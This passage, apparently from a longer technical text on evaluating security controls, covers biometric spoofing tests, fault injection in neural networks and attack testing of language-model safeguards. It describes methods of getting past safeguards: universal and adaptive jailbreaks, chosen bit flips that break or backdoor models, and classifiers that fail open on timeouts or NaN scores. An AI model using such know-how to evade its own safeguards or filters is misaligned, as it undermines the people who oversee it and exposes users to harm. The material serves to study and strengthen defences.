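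$$N = \frac{245 \times 244}{2} = 29{,}890 \qquad p_{\max} \approx \frac{1.61}{29{,}890} \approx 0.0054\%$$

(The document gives 0.00535%.) The factor is 1.61 because FIDO requires only 80% confidence, and $-\ln 0.2$ is 1.61. At 95% confidence the bound would be $3/29{,}890$, almost exactly the 0.01% limit. At 80% confidence, 180 people would have been enough to meet that limit.

An 80% confidence level is lenient because, if the method works as intended, a product whose true rate is exactly at the limit still passes about one time in five. FIDO argues that vendors aim well below the limit because they don't want to risk failing. That is reasonable for a vendor with a good product, but a vendor with a borderline one may prefer to take the chance.

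The bigger problem is that the 29,890 pairs are not independent, because each person belongs to 244 of them. For a weakness concentrated in a few people's enrolments, the relevant sample size is 245, the number of people. Suppose one owner in 500 has such a poor enrolment that it accepts one stranger in ten, while everyone else's enrolment accepts no strangers. The false accept rate is then 0.02%, twice the limit. With 29,890 independent comparisons, the product would have only a 0.25% chance of producing no false accepts. But a group of 245 people has a 61% chance of including no such owner, in which case the test finds no errors.

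### Resampling people instead of comparisons

When the test does produce false accepts, the laboratory uses bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result could vary by drawing new samples from the data already collected. Drawing single comparisons at random would treat them as independent. FIDO therefore has the laboratory start with people:

1. Draw 245 people at random from the 245 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
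2. For each person drawn, draw 244 enrolments belonging to other people, again with replacement.
3. For each person drawn, draw from that person's stored transactions, again with replacement.
4. Calculate the false accept rate in the resulting sample.

The laboratory repeats this at least 1,000 times. The product passes if at least 80% of the resulting rates are below 1 in 10,000.

FIDO simulated the procedure with five transactions per person, which makes $245 \times 5 \times 244$, or 298,900, comparisons. (The current test uses ten per person, so it has twice as many.) In the simulation, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 30 false accepts. The 80% confidence limit reached that rate at 23 false accepts, an average of about 1 in 13,000, so a product can accept strangers around 20 times in such a test and still be certified. The 95% limit would have reached it at 17.

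The simulation scattered its errors at random over all the comparisons, but real errors may cluster, and resampling people accounts for this. If all 23 errors came from one person whose face unlocked other people's phones, about 26% of the bootstrap samples would include that person at least twice and would typically have 46 errors or more. Over a fifth of the samples would then exceed the limit, so the product would fail.

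However, this protection does not extend to errors that cluster on one enrolment, because in step 2 the laboratory draws a fresh set of enrolments for each person. If 23 different strangers each unlocked the same owner's phone once, the procedure would treat the errors as scattered, although they all came from one bad enrolment. Bootstrapping also does not help after a run with no errors, since every sample drawn from that data will have no errors.

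### Photos, masks and moulded fingertips

None of these figures describes an attacker who prepares a fake. FIDO sorts fakes into three levels by the effort they need and tests products only against the lower two:

| Level | Attacker's effort | Examples for faces | Examples for fingerprints | Types tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, no special skill, standard equipment | Printed photo; photo on a phone screen; simple deepfake made from one photo | Printout of a print left on a surface | 6 |
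| B | Up to a week, some skill | Paper mask; video of the victim; simple deepfake made from several images | Gelatine or silicone cast from a mould | 8 |
| C | More than a week, expert | Silicone mask; 3D-printed face | Finger model that reproduces sweat or veins | None |

The levels are a simplified version of the attack-potential scores that smartcard evaluators use, with an added factor for how hard it is to get a copy of the victim's face or fingerprint. FIDO does not give separate scores for devising an attack and repeating it.

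The certificate provides no evidence about Level C attacks, and some of them are affordable. *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024) describes a custom silicone mask from 2018 that cost more than $3,000. That is a lot to spend on getting into a stranger's phone, but little compared with the money in a large bank account.

For each of the 14 types, the laboratory makes one fake for each of 15 enrolled people, for a total of 210. Four of the Level B types have to suit the technology in the product. Before using a fake, the testers check that it works as intended, for instance by trying it on a similar system without fake detection. They then use each fake in ten transactions, which makes 150 per type. The product may accept at most 10 of the 150 to meet the 7% limit, or at most 22 to meet the 15% limit, and it has to pass for every type separately.

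That last rule matters because attackers choose the type of fake that works best. If a product accepted 10 attacks with one type and none with the other 13, its average over all 2,100 transactions would be under 0.5%, but an attacker who knew which type to use would succeed 6.7% of the time. ISO/IEC's *Informační technologie* (2024), the Czech edition of the international testing standard 30107-3, recommends the highest rate among the tested types as the more reliable security measure. For all types $i$ that an attacker with attack potential $AP$ could make, this is

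$$IAPAR_{AP} = \max_{i}\ IAPAR_i$$

The limits for fakes apply to the raw count, with no allowance for chance, unlike the limits for false accepts and false rejects. If the 150 transactions were independent, a product with a true acceptance rate of 9% for one type of fake would pass the 7% limit for that type about one time in five. The transactions are probably not independent, because one mould may be better than another. Even if the product rejects all 150, the 95% upper bound on its true acceptance rate is 2% for independent transactions. The bound rises to 18% if each fake either always works or never does, because the test then has only 15 independent results.

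The rate at which a system accepts fakes also depends heavily on the matching threshold. In an example in ISO/IEC 30107-3, a very strict threshold rejects every fake but also rejects the owner 65% of the time. A more usable threshold rejects only 1% of the owner's transactions but accepts 41% of the fakes. The standard therefore requires laboratories to report the sum of the two error rates, which is 65% in the first case and 42% in the second. This makes it harder to advertise a product as stopping every fake when it does so by rejecting nearly everyone, but the sum gives equal weight to rejecting the owner and accepting a fake.

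### Five tries with a fake finger

At BioLevel 2+, the limit for fakes is 700 times the limit for false accepts. A stranger who makes five independent tries with his own face, at 0.01% each, has a 0.05% chance of unlocking the phone. An attacker with a fake that the product accepts 7% of the time has a chance of

$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^5 \approx 30\%$$

With the 15% limit for BioLevels 1 and 1+, the chance is 56%. These figures assume that the tries are independent. At the other extreme, if one fake in 15 worked every time and the rest never did, the attacker's chance would stay at about 7% however many tries the phone allowed. In practice, fakes probably fall between these extremes, and an attacker who can practise on another phone of the same model will do better.

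A limit on tries is therefore essential. FIDO requires one and checks it when certifying the complete login device, but recommends switching it off while the laboratory tests the biometric component. The laboratory tries 14 fakes ten times each on every enrolled person's phone, so a phone that locked after five failures would stop the test halfway through the first fake. Switching the limit off also lets the laboratory measure the chance of success on each try, which a buyer can use to estimate the risk for any number of tries. But the buyer must then check that the finished product has a limit. Five transactions can also include more than five attempts, since the vendor decides how many attempts make up a transaction.

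### When one fake is enough to fail

Common Criteria evaluators test more strictly for fakes. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (the 19989 series, 2020) adapts the Common Criteria method to biometric products. Evaluators first run a functional test much like FIDO's, with a standard set of fakes and maximum error rates. If the product passes, they try to defeat it with fakes of their own design.

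In this second stage, the product fails if evaluators can build even one "golden fake" with no more effort than the product is supposed to withstand, even if its error rates in the functional test were excellent. ISO/IEC 30107-3, which summarises the approach, uses the term for an attack that reproducibly breaches the product's security.

Suppose a tester with some skill spends four days making a silicone fingertip that unlocks one person's phone in eight of ten attempts, while the other 14 fingertips of the same type fail in all ten of theirs. Under FIDO's rules, the product has accepted 8 of 150 attacks, or 5.3%, and passes at BioLevel 2+. Under Common Criteria, the evaluators would refine the fingertip that worked, and the product would fail if they could repeat the attack reliably.

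This stage needs far fewer trials than estimating a small rate. ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes a two-phase search in which evaluators try many fakes, then concentrate on any that worked. Under the strictest version, a fake counts as successful once it has worked in both phases. But the result depends on the evaluators' skill, and the standard warns that results for tested fakes provide no information about untested ones.

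Evaluators score an attack on a biometric product by much the same factors as an attack on a smartcard, but they also consider how hard it is to obtain the victim's biometric data and how often the attack succeeds. A face is easier to copy than a secret key because people post pictures of themselves. A fake that works once in 50 tries is less useful to an attacker than one that works every time.

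Like FIDO, ISO/IEC 19989 largely leaves out people whose natural features match unusually many others. Evaluators are unlikely to find such people by searching for them, but they should follow up if one appears in the matching test. ISO/IEC is revising the series, and its committee was reviewing a draft of the general part in April 2026. The part on fakes was at an earlier stage, so the 2020 edition still applies to fakes.

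### Video that never passes through the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker uses software to feed a stored or generated video into the system as though the camera had just recorded it, without showing the camera anything. This matters most when a bank or government office checks identity remotely, since the attacker may control the phone or computer that sends the video.

FIDO has a separate programme for such services, which compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. They must limit users to five transactions. They may accept at most 7% of attacks with each type of fake and 4% of attacks overall, or 84 of 2,100. The laboratory shows deepfakes to the camera on a screen but does not try to inject them. Instead, it checks the vendor's documentation of its protections against injection. FIDO has said that future versions may include more extensive evaluation, possibly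 with penetration testing.

Ordinary IT security can help, for example by confirming that the images came from a genuine camera. A biometric check can also add an unpredictable challenge, such as coloured light that changes in a random order or a phrase the user must speak, so that the attacker has to generate a suitable video in real time. This protection weakens as attackers' software gets faster, so a test result may become outdated sooner than one for paper masks.

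ISO/IEC 19989 covers injected data only if the attack exploits a weakness in recognition, for example with an artificial sample that matches many people, and leaves other injection attacks to general IT security evaluation. A proposed ISO/IEC standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, would cover testing for injected data but not for attacks made in front of the camera, so a service that faces both would need a separate test for each.

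## Fault testing of neural networks

Laboratories that certify face unlock test an intact phone with different faces, whereas functional-safety engineers deliberately break equipment and observe how it behaves. The engineers' method also works on neural networks, because the chips that run them can fail like any others. But a network can give a wrong answer even when its hardware and code work as intended, so testers first have to decide what counts as a fault.

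### Four places for a fault

Suppose a request classifier misses a prohibited request because its training data contained nothing similar. No part is broken. The car industry calls this a performance limitation and deals with it in a separate standard, ISO 21448. Other wrong answers do have a fault behind them:

| Where the fault lies | Example in a request classifier | How testers cause it |
|---|---|---|
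| Hardware | A flipped bit changes a stored number | Flip a bit in a running copy |
| Data or training | Annotators label some prohibited requests as harmless | Change labels and train again |
| Inputs | Users adopt slang that the training data lacks | Send unfamiliar or distorted requests |
| Surrounding software | A program cuts off long requests before the classifier sees them | Shorten, delay or drop messages between programs |

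Unfamiliar inputs are a borderline case, since the change is in the world and the classifier is the same as before.

Hardware faults differ in how long they last. A flipped bit in an activation, an intermediate number that the network computes for one input, affects one answer, while a flipped bit in a stored weight, a number set by training, affects every answer until someone reloads the model. A hardware fault during training can end up in every copy of the finished model, which turns a random fault into a systematic one. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes injecting such faults into the matrix multiplications of a training run at higher rates than those reported for large training systems. The experiment is therefore a stress test and does not estimate how often training goes wrong.

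A system that keeps learning in use can acquire a lasting fault at any time. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) injected a single infinite value into a simulated traffic-light controller that learns as it runs. The fault corrupted less than 4% of the controller's table of learned values, but vehicles' total waiting time rose 148-fold. The researchers also kept three copies of the table and took a majority vote, which corrected the faults in their tests. However, the copies share their inputs and the voting code, and a glitch could still halt the device.

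### A campaign with single flipped bits

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. They used 13 sets of test questions on reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming, and about 3,000 hours of GPU time. Each trial had four steps:

1. Run the model without a fault and record its answer. The model always takes the most likely next word, so repeated runs agree.
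2. Choose a random place in the network and a stage of the calculation.
3. Flip one bit there. A "memory fault" changes a weight just before the network uses it, and a "computation fault" changes an activation just after the network computes it.
4. Let the model finish and mark the answer.

The fault test was repeated ten times per question. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Microsoft's Phi model scored 84.0% without faults. A computation fault while the model was reading the question lowered the score to 82.7%, and one while it was producing the first word lowered it to 79.4%. Later faults made no difference because the first word was the answer. For longer outputs, memory faults did more damage than computation faults because a wrong weight affects every new word. The largest average loss was 5 percentage points, on a programming test.

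The errors from most bit flips faded as they passed through the network, because later layers partly correct them. Flips in the last three or four blocks had fewer layers after them, so they did slightly more harm than earlier flips. The position of the bit within the number mattered much more than the layer. Phi's BoolQ score was 62.8% with a flip in the highest exponent bit and at least 80% with a flip in any other bit. In the 16-bit format the researchers used, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. In bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, it turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, and Huang and colleagues found that models using bfloat16 recovered least well.

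These losses apply only when a fault occurs. If a flip affected one answer in a million (a hypothetical rate), a loss of 4.65 points would add about 5 wrong answers per 100 million. Phi would get 16 million of those answers wrong without any faults. Random hardware faults are therefore likely to be a small part of a learned control's total error rate, even though they are the part that functional safety methods measure best.

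The injection method is also open to question. Huang and colleagues changed numbers from within the software that runs the model, and a single flip made this way may not reproduce real faults that disturb many numbers at once. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* rejects software-level injection because the resulting errors do not spread realistically, and instead flips bits in the registers that GPU instructions read. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) also uses instruction-level injection. Memory with error correction can repair a single flipped bit, so Huang and colleagues also tried two flips in the same weight. Phi's average score over all 13 tests was 64.0% with one flip and 61.9% with two.

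### Counting silent errors

Unlike a crash, which is easy to notice, a silent error changes the answer without warning, and testers find it by comparing the answer with the one from the fault-free run. Many studies report only the change in accuracy, which can hide a serious fault. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports 64 chosen bit flips in the language model Llama-2-7B. At least 14 of them made the model give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions, while accuracy fell by less than a tenth.

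Accuracy would be even more misleading for a safeguard. The classifier in the earlier illustration sees a million requests a day, 100 of them prohibited. If a fault makes it allow everything, it is still right 99.99% of the time. Testers should therefore count wrongly allowed requests (dangerous failures, in functional-safety terms) separately from wrongly blocked ones (mostly safe failures). None of the 13 test sets that Huang and colleagues used measures screening or refusal, so their percentages can't be used as a missed-attack rate.

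### Protections and their costs

One of the protections that Huang and colleagues tested is a checksum. A network layer multiplies a matrix of activations $A$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Adding up the rows before or after the multiplication should give the same result:

$$\mathbf{1}^T (AW) = (\mathbf{1}^T A)\,W$$

For example, if the rows of $A$ are (1, 2) and (3, 4) and $W$ is the column (5, 6), the outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Adding the rows of $A$ first gives (4, 6), and $4 \times 5 + 6 \times 6$ is also 56. If a flipped bit turns 39 into 7, the sums no longer match. Applying this check to about 31% of the multiplication work, in the layers where errors do the most harm, avoided 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss, which is a different measure from diagnostic coverage. Both sums use the same $W$, so the check misses a weight that was already wrong in memory.

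Another protection computes the first word twice and compares the results. It caught 82% of the faults that lowered accuracy, but it made users wait 3.4% longer for that word. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored context that both calculations start from. Lockstep processors are also vulnerable to common-cause failures of this kind.

A third option is to do the most sensitive multiplications with 8-bit integers, which have no exponent to corrupt. On BoolQ, this raised Phi's score by 2.4 points when a fault occurred but lowered it by 1.1 points when none did. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if more than about 31% of answers were affected by a fault.

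### Random flips and chosen flips

Two studies compare random bit flips with flips chosen by an attacker. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, counted a model as failed when its perplexity exceeded 100, which is roughly the uncertainty of guessing the next word from 100 equally likely options. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, tested language models on 50 mathematics questions. The table shows their results for flipped sign bits, which reverse the sign of a weight.

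| Model | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (Liu and Chen) | 15.5 million per trial: 1 of 1,000 trials failed | Failed within 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Liu and Chen) | 15.7 million per trial: 34 of 1,000 trials failed | Failed within 18 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 78% correct without faults (Galil and colleagues) | 27: 70% correct | 2: 0% correct |
| Nemotron Nano 8B, 94% correct without faults (Galil and colleagues) | 100: 92% correct | 17: 0% correct |

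Llama-2-7B failed once in about 15.5 billion random bit flips, but an attacker who chose which bits to flip needed at most 18. A random campaign is therefore almost no evidence of how a model withstands chosen flips, for the same reason that diagnostic coverage is little evidence of how a car chip withstands glitch attacks. Even the random results depend on which bits the tester includes. When Galil and colleagues flipped the highest exponent bit of one random weight in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model's score dropped to 6%.

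An attacker needs some way to change the stored weights, and most people who attack a language model can only send it text. The danger is greater if the attacker holds the device or runs programs on the same machine. Most of these experiments made the model useless, which an operator would soon notice. Liu and Chen cite other work in which a single bit flip planted a hidden backdoor. In a safeguard, that would be worse than a breakdown.

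Liu and Chen traced some failures to weights that multiply unusually large activations. In one small model, a single activation reached about 6 while its neighbours stayed within ±0.2, so an error in the weights multiplying it did at least 30 times as much damage. Their defence mixes the activations to spread large values over many positions, and adjusts the weights so that the product stays the same apart from rounding. Spreading one value evenly over 1,024 positions reduces its peak by a factor of 32.

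With this defence, none of the 1,000 random trials per model failed. This shows only that the failure rate is below 0.3% by the zero-failure bound, and three of the four models failed in only 0.1% or 0.2% of trials even without the defence. The worst perplexities are better evidence, with Llama-2-7B's falling from 934 to 6.4. Six of eight models also withstood 100 flips chosen by a new search on the protected versions, and the other two failed after 79 and 99. The defence made reading a prompt 5% to 14% slower. It covers the weights of the main layers but not other stored numbers, such as the scale factors that convert 8-bit weights back to their real size.

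Detecting a fault helps only if the response is sound. Liu and Chen also tested RADAR, an older defence that suppresses any group of weights in which it finds an error. With millions of random flips, it suppressed so many groups that the model failed in every trial. A simpler safeguard is to compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights with the original and reload the weights if the two differ. This catches both chosen and random flips, but only when the check runs.

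### Injecting wrong, late and missing answers

Testers can also inject the effect of a fault without specifying its cause. They make a component's output wrong, late or missing and observe the whole system. The same test applies whether the cause is a flipped bit, a gap in the training data or a loose cable.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a simulated car that had to cross a road between five other vehicles. They altered the list of objects that the perception system passed to the steering and braking software. Of 18,356 simulations, 8,695 had no injected fault, and about 1% of those ended in a collision. Injection multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09 overall:

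| Injected fault | Collision odds compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 times |
| Part of the view is blank | 4.92 times |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 times |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 times |
| Information arrives about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.81 times |

A sixth fault, which misstated the vehicles' distance from the intersection, had no statistically significant effect on collisions. The phantom vehicle shows that false alarms can also be dangerous, and testing the perception system alone would not reveal this danger.

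The odds ratios probably understate the effect of a fault, because about 40% of the runs labelled as injected contained none. In half of the injection settings, a random draw at the start of each run decided whether it would contain a fault, with a probability that ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18%. The study covers only one intersection and a deliberately simple driving program, so it ranks faults for that system and does not estimate accident rates on real roads.

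### When a safeguard does not answer

The same method can test what a system does when a safeguard classifier crashes or takes too long. The system fails open if it lets the request through and fails closed if it blocks the request. Neither is right for every control. An electrically locked fire exit should unlock in a power cut, but a vault should stay locked.

Suppose the classifier from the earlier illustration is unavailable 0.1% of the time, at random moments. Failing open lets through about one extra prohibited request every ten days, on top of the five a day that the classifier misses. Failing closed refuses about 1,000 extra legitimate requests a day. On these figures, failing open looks better. But if attackers can make the classifier time out, a system that fails open has no protection against them, and one that fails closed lets them lock out everyone else.

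Testers can put a small program between the classifier and the rest of the system and make it return faulty answers:

| Injected fault | What to check |
|---|---|
| No reply | Does the model receive the request after the time limit? |
| Crash and restart | Do requests skip the classifier in the meantime? |
| A score that is not a number | Which way does the comparison with the threshold go? |
| "Block" arrives late | How much of the answer has the user already seen? |
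| The score of a different request | Does the system notice the mismatch? |

The third fault is an output of NaN ("not a number"), which a network can produce after an overflow. In standard computer arithmetic, $s(x) \ge t$ and $s(x) < t$ are both false when $s(x)$ is NaN. Software that blocks a request if $s(x) \ge t$ will let the request through, while software that allows a request only if $s(x) < t$ will block it. The two rules give the same result for every ordinary score, so testing a working classifier will not reveal which one the software uses.

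Applications built on someone else's filter need the same tests. Microsoft advises developers who use its Azure OpenAI service to check that the filter's result contains no error object. This suggests that a response can arrive even when the filter has failed, so an application that skips the check may fail open without its developer knowing.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a fail-closed design for robots that take commands from a language model. A command is rejected if the mission has expired, a field is missing or the checking program has an error, and commands can reach the motors only through the checker. A few emergency actions, such as stopping or asking a person for help, are approved in advance so that the robot can still stop if the checker fails. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) describes a mobile network controller that keeps following the last plan that passed its checks if the language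 model times out, and logs the event. That works when the old plan is still suitable, but a request classifier has no earlier decision to reuse for a new request.

Refusal training is harder to test this way because it gives no error message when it fails. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current models fail open, meaning that a model complies if a prompt suppresses part of its refusal mechanism. The paper proposes training refusal into several independent pathways. A fault test for this design would disable one pathway at a time and count how many prohibited requests the model then answers.

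### What the safety standards ask for

Ordinary software verification falls short when nobody can trace a requirement to a part of the trained network. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, offers guidance for such cases but sets no binding requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** existing functional-safety standards are sufficient.
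- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of the problem, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

One product can contain components from several classes. The program libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely Class II or III. For Class II, developers choose the properties the system needs, then find methods and acceptance criteria for collecting data, training the model and running it. The line between Classes II and III therefore depends on whether the developer can make a convincing case for those methods, so two assessors could disagree about the same network.

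The report also grades how the technology is used. The full text is available in an identical national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the reactor shut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions | A network decides when to close the valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A network looks for signs of a failing sensor |
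| B1, B2 | Used only in development, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions in the resulting function | A tool helps engineers to design the shut-off |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network controls the reactor and affects how often the shut-off has to act |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | A network in an isolated program forecasts sales |

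At levels A1 to C, the scheme allows learning only during development, while at level D the AI may keep learning in use. A shut-off that retrained itself in use would therefore fall outside the scheme.

Carmakers have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It connects ISO 26262 with ISO 21448 by covering both faults in AI components and wrong outputs from components that work as designed. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's hazards, specify and check the data, test the result, and set out the evidence in an assurance case. They must also monitor the component after release.

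ISO and IEC are turning the guidance in TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. These requirements cover AI within a safety function, conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI tools for developing safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains worked examples, and its committee draft was open for comment until 11 April 2026. IEC has been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508 to replace the 2010 second edition.

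## Attack testing of language-model safeguards

Fault injection shows what happens when a safeguard breaks down, but most people who want prohibited help from a language model face a safeguard that is working normally. They look for a jailbreak, which is a way of asking that gets past the safeguard. A universal jailbreak works for nearly any prohibited request. Testers search for jailbreaks as attackers would and record how much effort the search takes. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret than one that succeeds within minutes.

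### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates robustness

A defence can withstand a standard attack and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Researchers first ran into this problem when they tried to protect image classifiers. The standard attack calculates how the classifier's score responds to each pixel, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely. Many defences added a step, such as rounding, that made this calculation fail, so the attack found nothing and the inventors reported that the classifier was robust. But images that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker who knew about the rounding could find them by replacing it with a smooth approximation during the calculation. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

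*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated thirteen more, although their developers had tried to test them adaptively. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in language models when it tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

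The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, an outside partner sent it harmful cybersecurity requests, both plainly worded and combined with 30 public jailbreaks, and it complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same launch version of the safeguards and developed a jailbreak for single questions of this kind within a few hours.

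Developers can train their safeguards on any public attack, so passing a test of public attacks mostly shows that they trained on those attacks. Failing the test is more informative, because it means an attacker can get past the safeguards without inventing a new attack.

### What a test has to specify

Testers should first list the prohibited tasks. The model must be able to do each task when its safeguards are off. Otherwise, a failed attack may show only that the model lacks the skill. For this reason, Anthropic chose cyber tasks that models about as capable as two of its older ones could usually complete. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models by the research non-profit FAR.AI, used 360 requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Outside experts reviewed half of the requests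 to check that they made technical sense and had no innocent version.

A test report should also state the tester's access and budget, because the hours spent are hard to interpret without them. A tester who can send requests from a program, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, can try far more attacks in an hour than someone typing into a chat window.

Somebody then has to decide which answers amount to harmful help. A model may start an answer willingly and still give nothing useful. Timm and colleagues had a language model score each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and compared its verdicts with 600 that people had made. The automated grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Misses on this scale matter because the researchers call a jailbreak universal only if it succeeds on at least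 75% of the requests in an area. If the grader missed the same share of successes for every jailbreak, one would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. The count of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably too low. (The grading also doesn't check whether the instructions are correct, which could make the danger look greater than it is.)

A stopping rule sets in advance when the search ends, for example after 500 hours or at the first universal jailbreak. Without one, a developer can fix each weakness as it turns up and publish the figures from the first period in which testers find nothing new. After a fix, the count should restart, and testers should try to adapt the attacks that used to work, because the time this takes is better evidence of the improvement than the old attacks' failure. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, had a jailbreak for an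 earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

With any result, testers should also report how often the safeguard blocks harmless requests, measured where false alarms are likely. Through its programming interface, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. But Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says the safeguards trigger in just under 5% of sessions. The figures probably differ so much because Fable 5 passes a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which often answers it. A count of refusals therefore leaves out cases where a security engineer asks a legitimate question and gets a weaker model's answer.

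Because of the handover, testers can also be wrong about which model they have broken. According to Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, one researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's earlier safeguards went through two large tests, with different results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for the model's answers. A language model generated their training examples from a "constitution", the researchers' list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward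 of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable.

A revised version of the safeguard blocked far fewer harmless requests. On 10,000 machine-written attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24% more computation. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration. Within about a week, 339 participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one by using a universal jailbreak.

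The second system was less strict, which may explain the different outcome, but the difference may also be due to luck. If contests produced one universal jailbreak on average, each would still have a 37% chance of producing none.

Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute, and reports that no attack got full answers to all eight test questions in 1,700 hours. Soon afterwards, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the original Constitutional Classifiers. Fable 5's cyber safeguards follow the newer design, in which a quick check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to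 a classifier. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying the automated attack on these safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, though it had some success with single questions.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures the strength of a model's safeguards by how long an expert needs to break them. It compares two models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. The Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for both. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier model, using a weakness that was already public, and more than 7 hours for the later one, which required a new jailbreak. The Institute describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase.

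Each figure is a single measurement, and search times depend partly on luck, so the factor of 40 is very uncertain. If search times follow an exponential distribution, like the waiting time for a random event, the 90% confidence interval for the true ratio is about 2 to 760. The testers may also have become more skilled between the two measurements, which would hide part of the improvement. The shift from exploiting a public weakness to inventing a new attack is firmer evidence of progress than the ratio.

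Progress was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, and a given model was often much easier to break in areas other than biology. A buyer also cannot assume that a capable model has strong safeguards, because differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness in data from a public attack contest.

### What a jailbreak costs

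FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the strength of safeguards in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had chosen. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area. Those that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to all 72. They tested the four models below in the summer of 2026:

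| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

A jailbreak counts in this table if it was universal in at least one of the five areas. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, versus 6.3% of the random ones, so skill greatly lowers the cost of finding a jailbreak. The dollar figures cover the model's usage fees but not the expert's time or the cost of building the toolkit.

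The estimated price of a jailbreak also depends heavily on how it is calculated. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, the launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24, which is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical paper also estimates that an attacker would pay $206 to find a single jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick first check and tests every candidate fully. The highest price is about 40 times the lowest, for the same model and kind of request. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so it deserves more trust than any single price.

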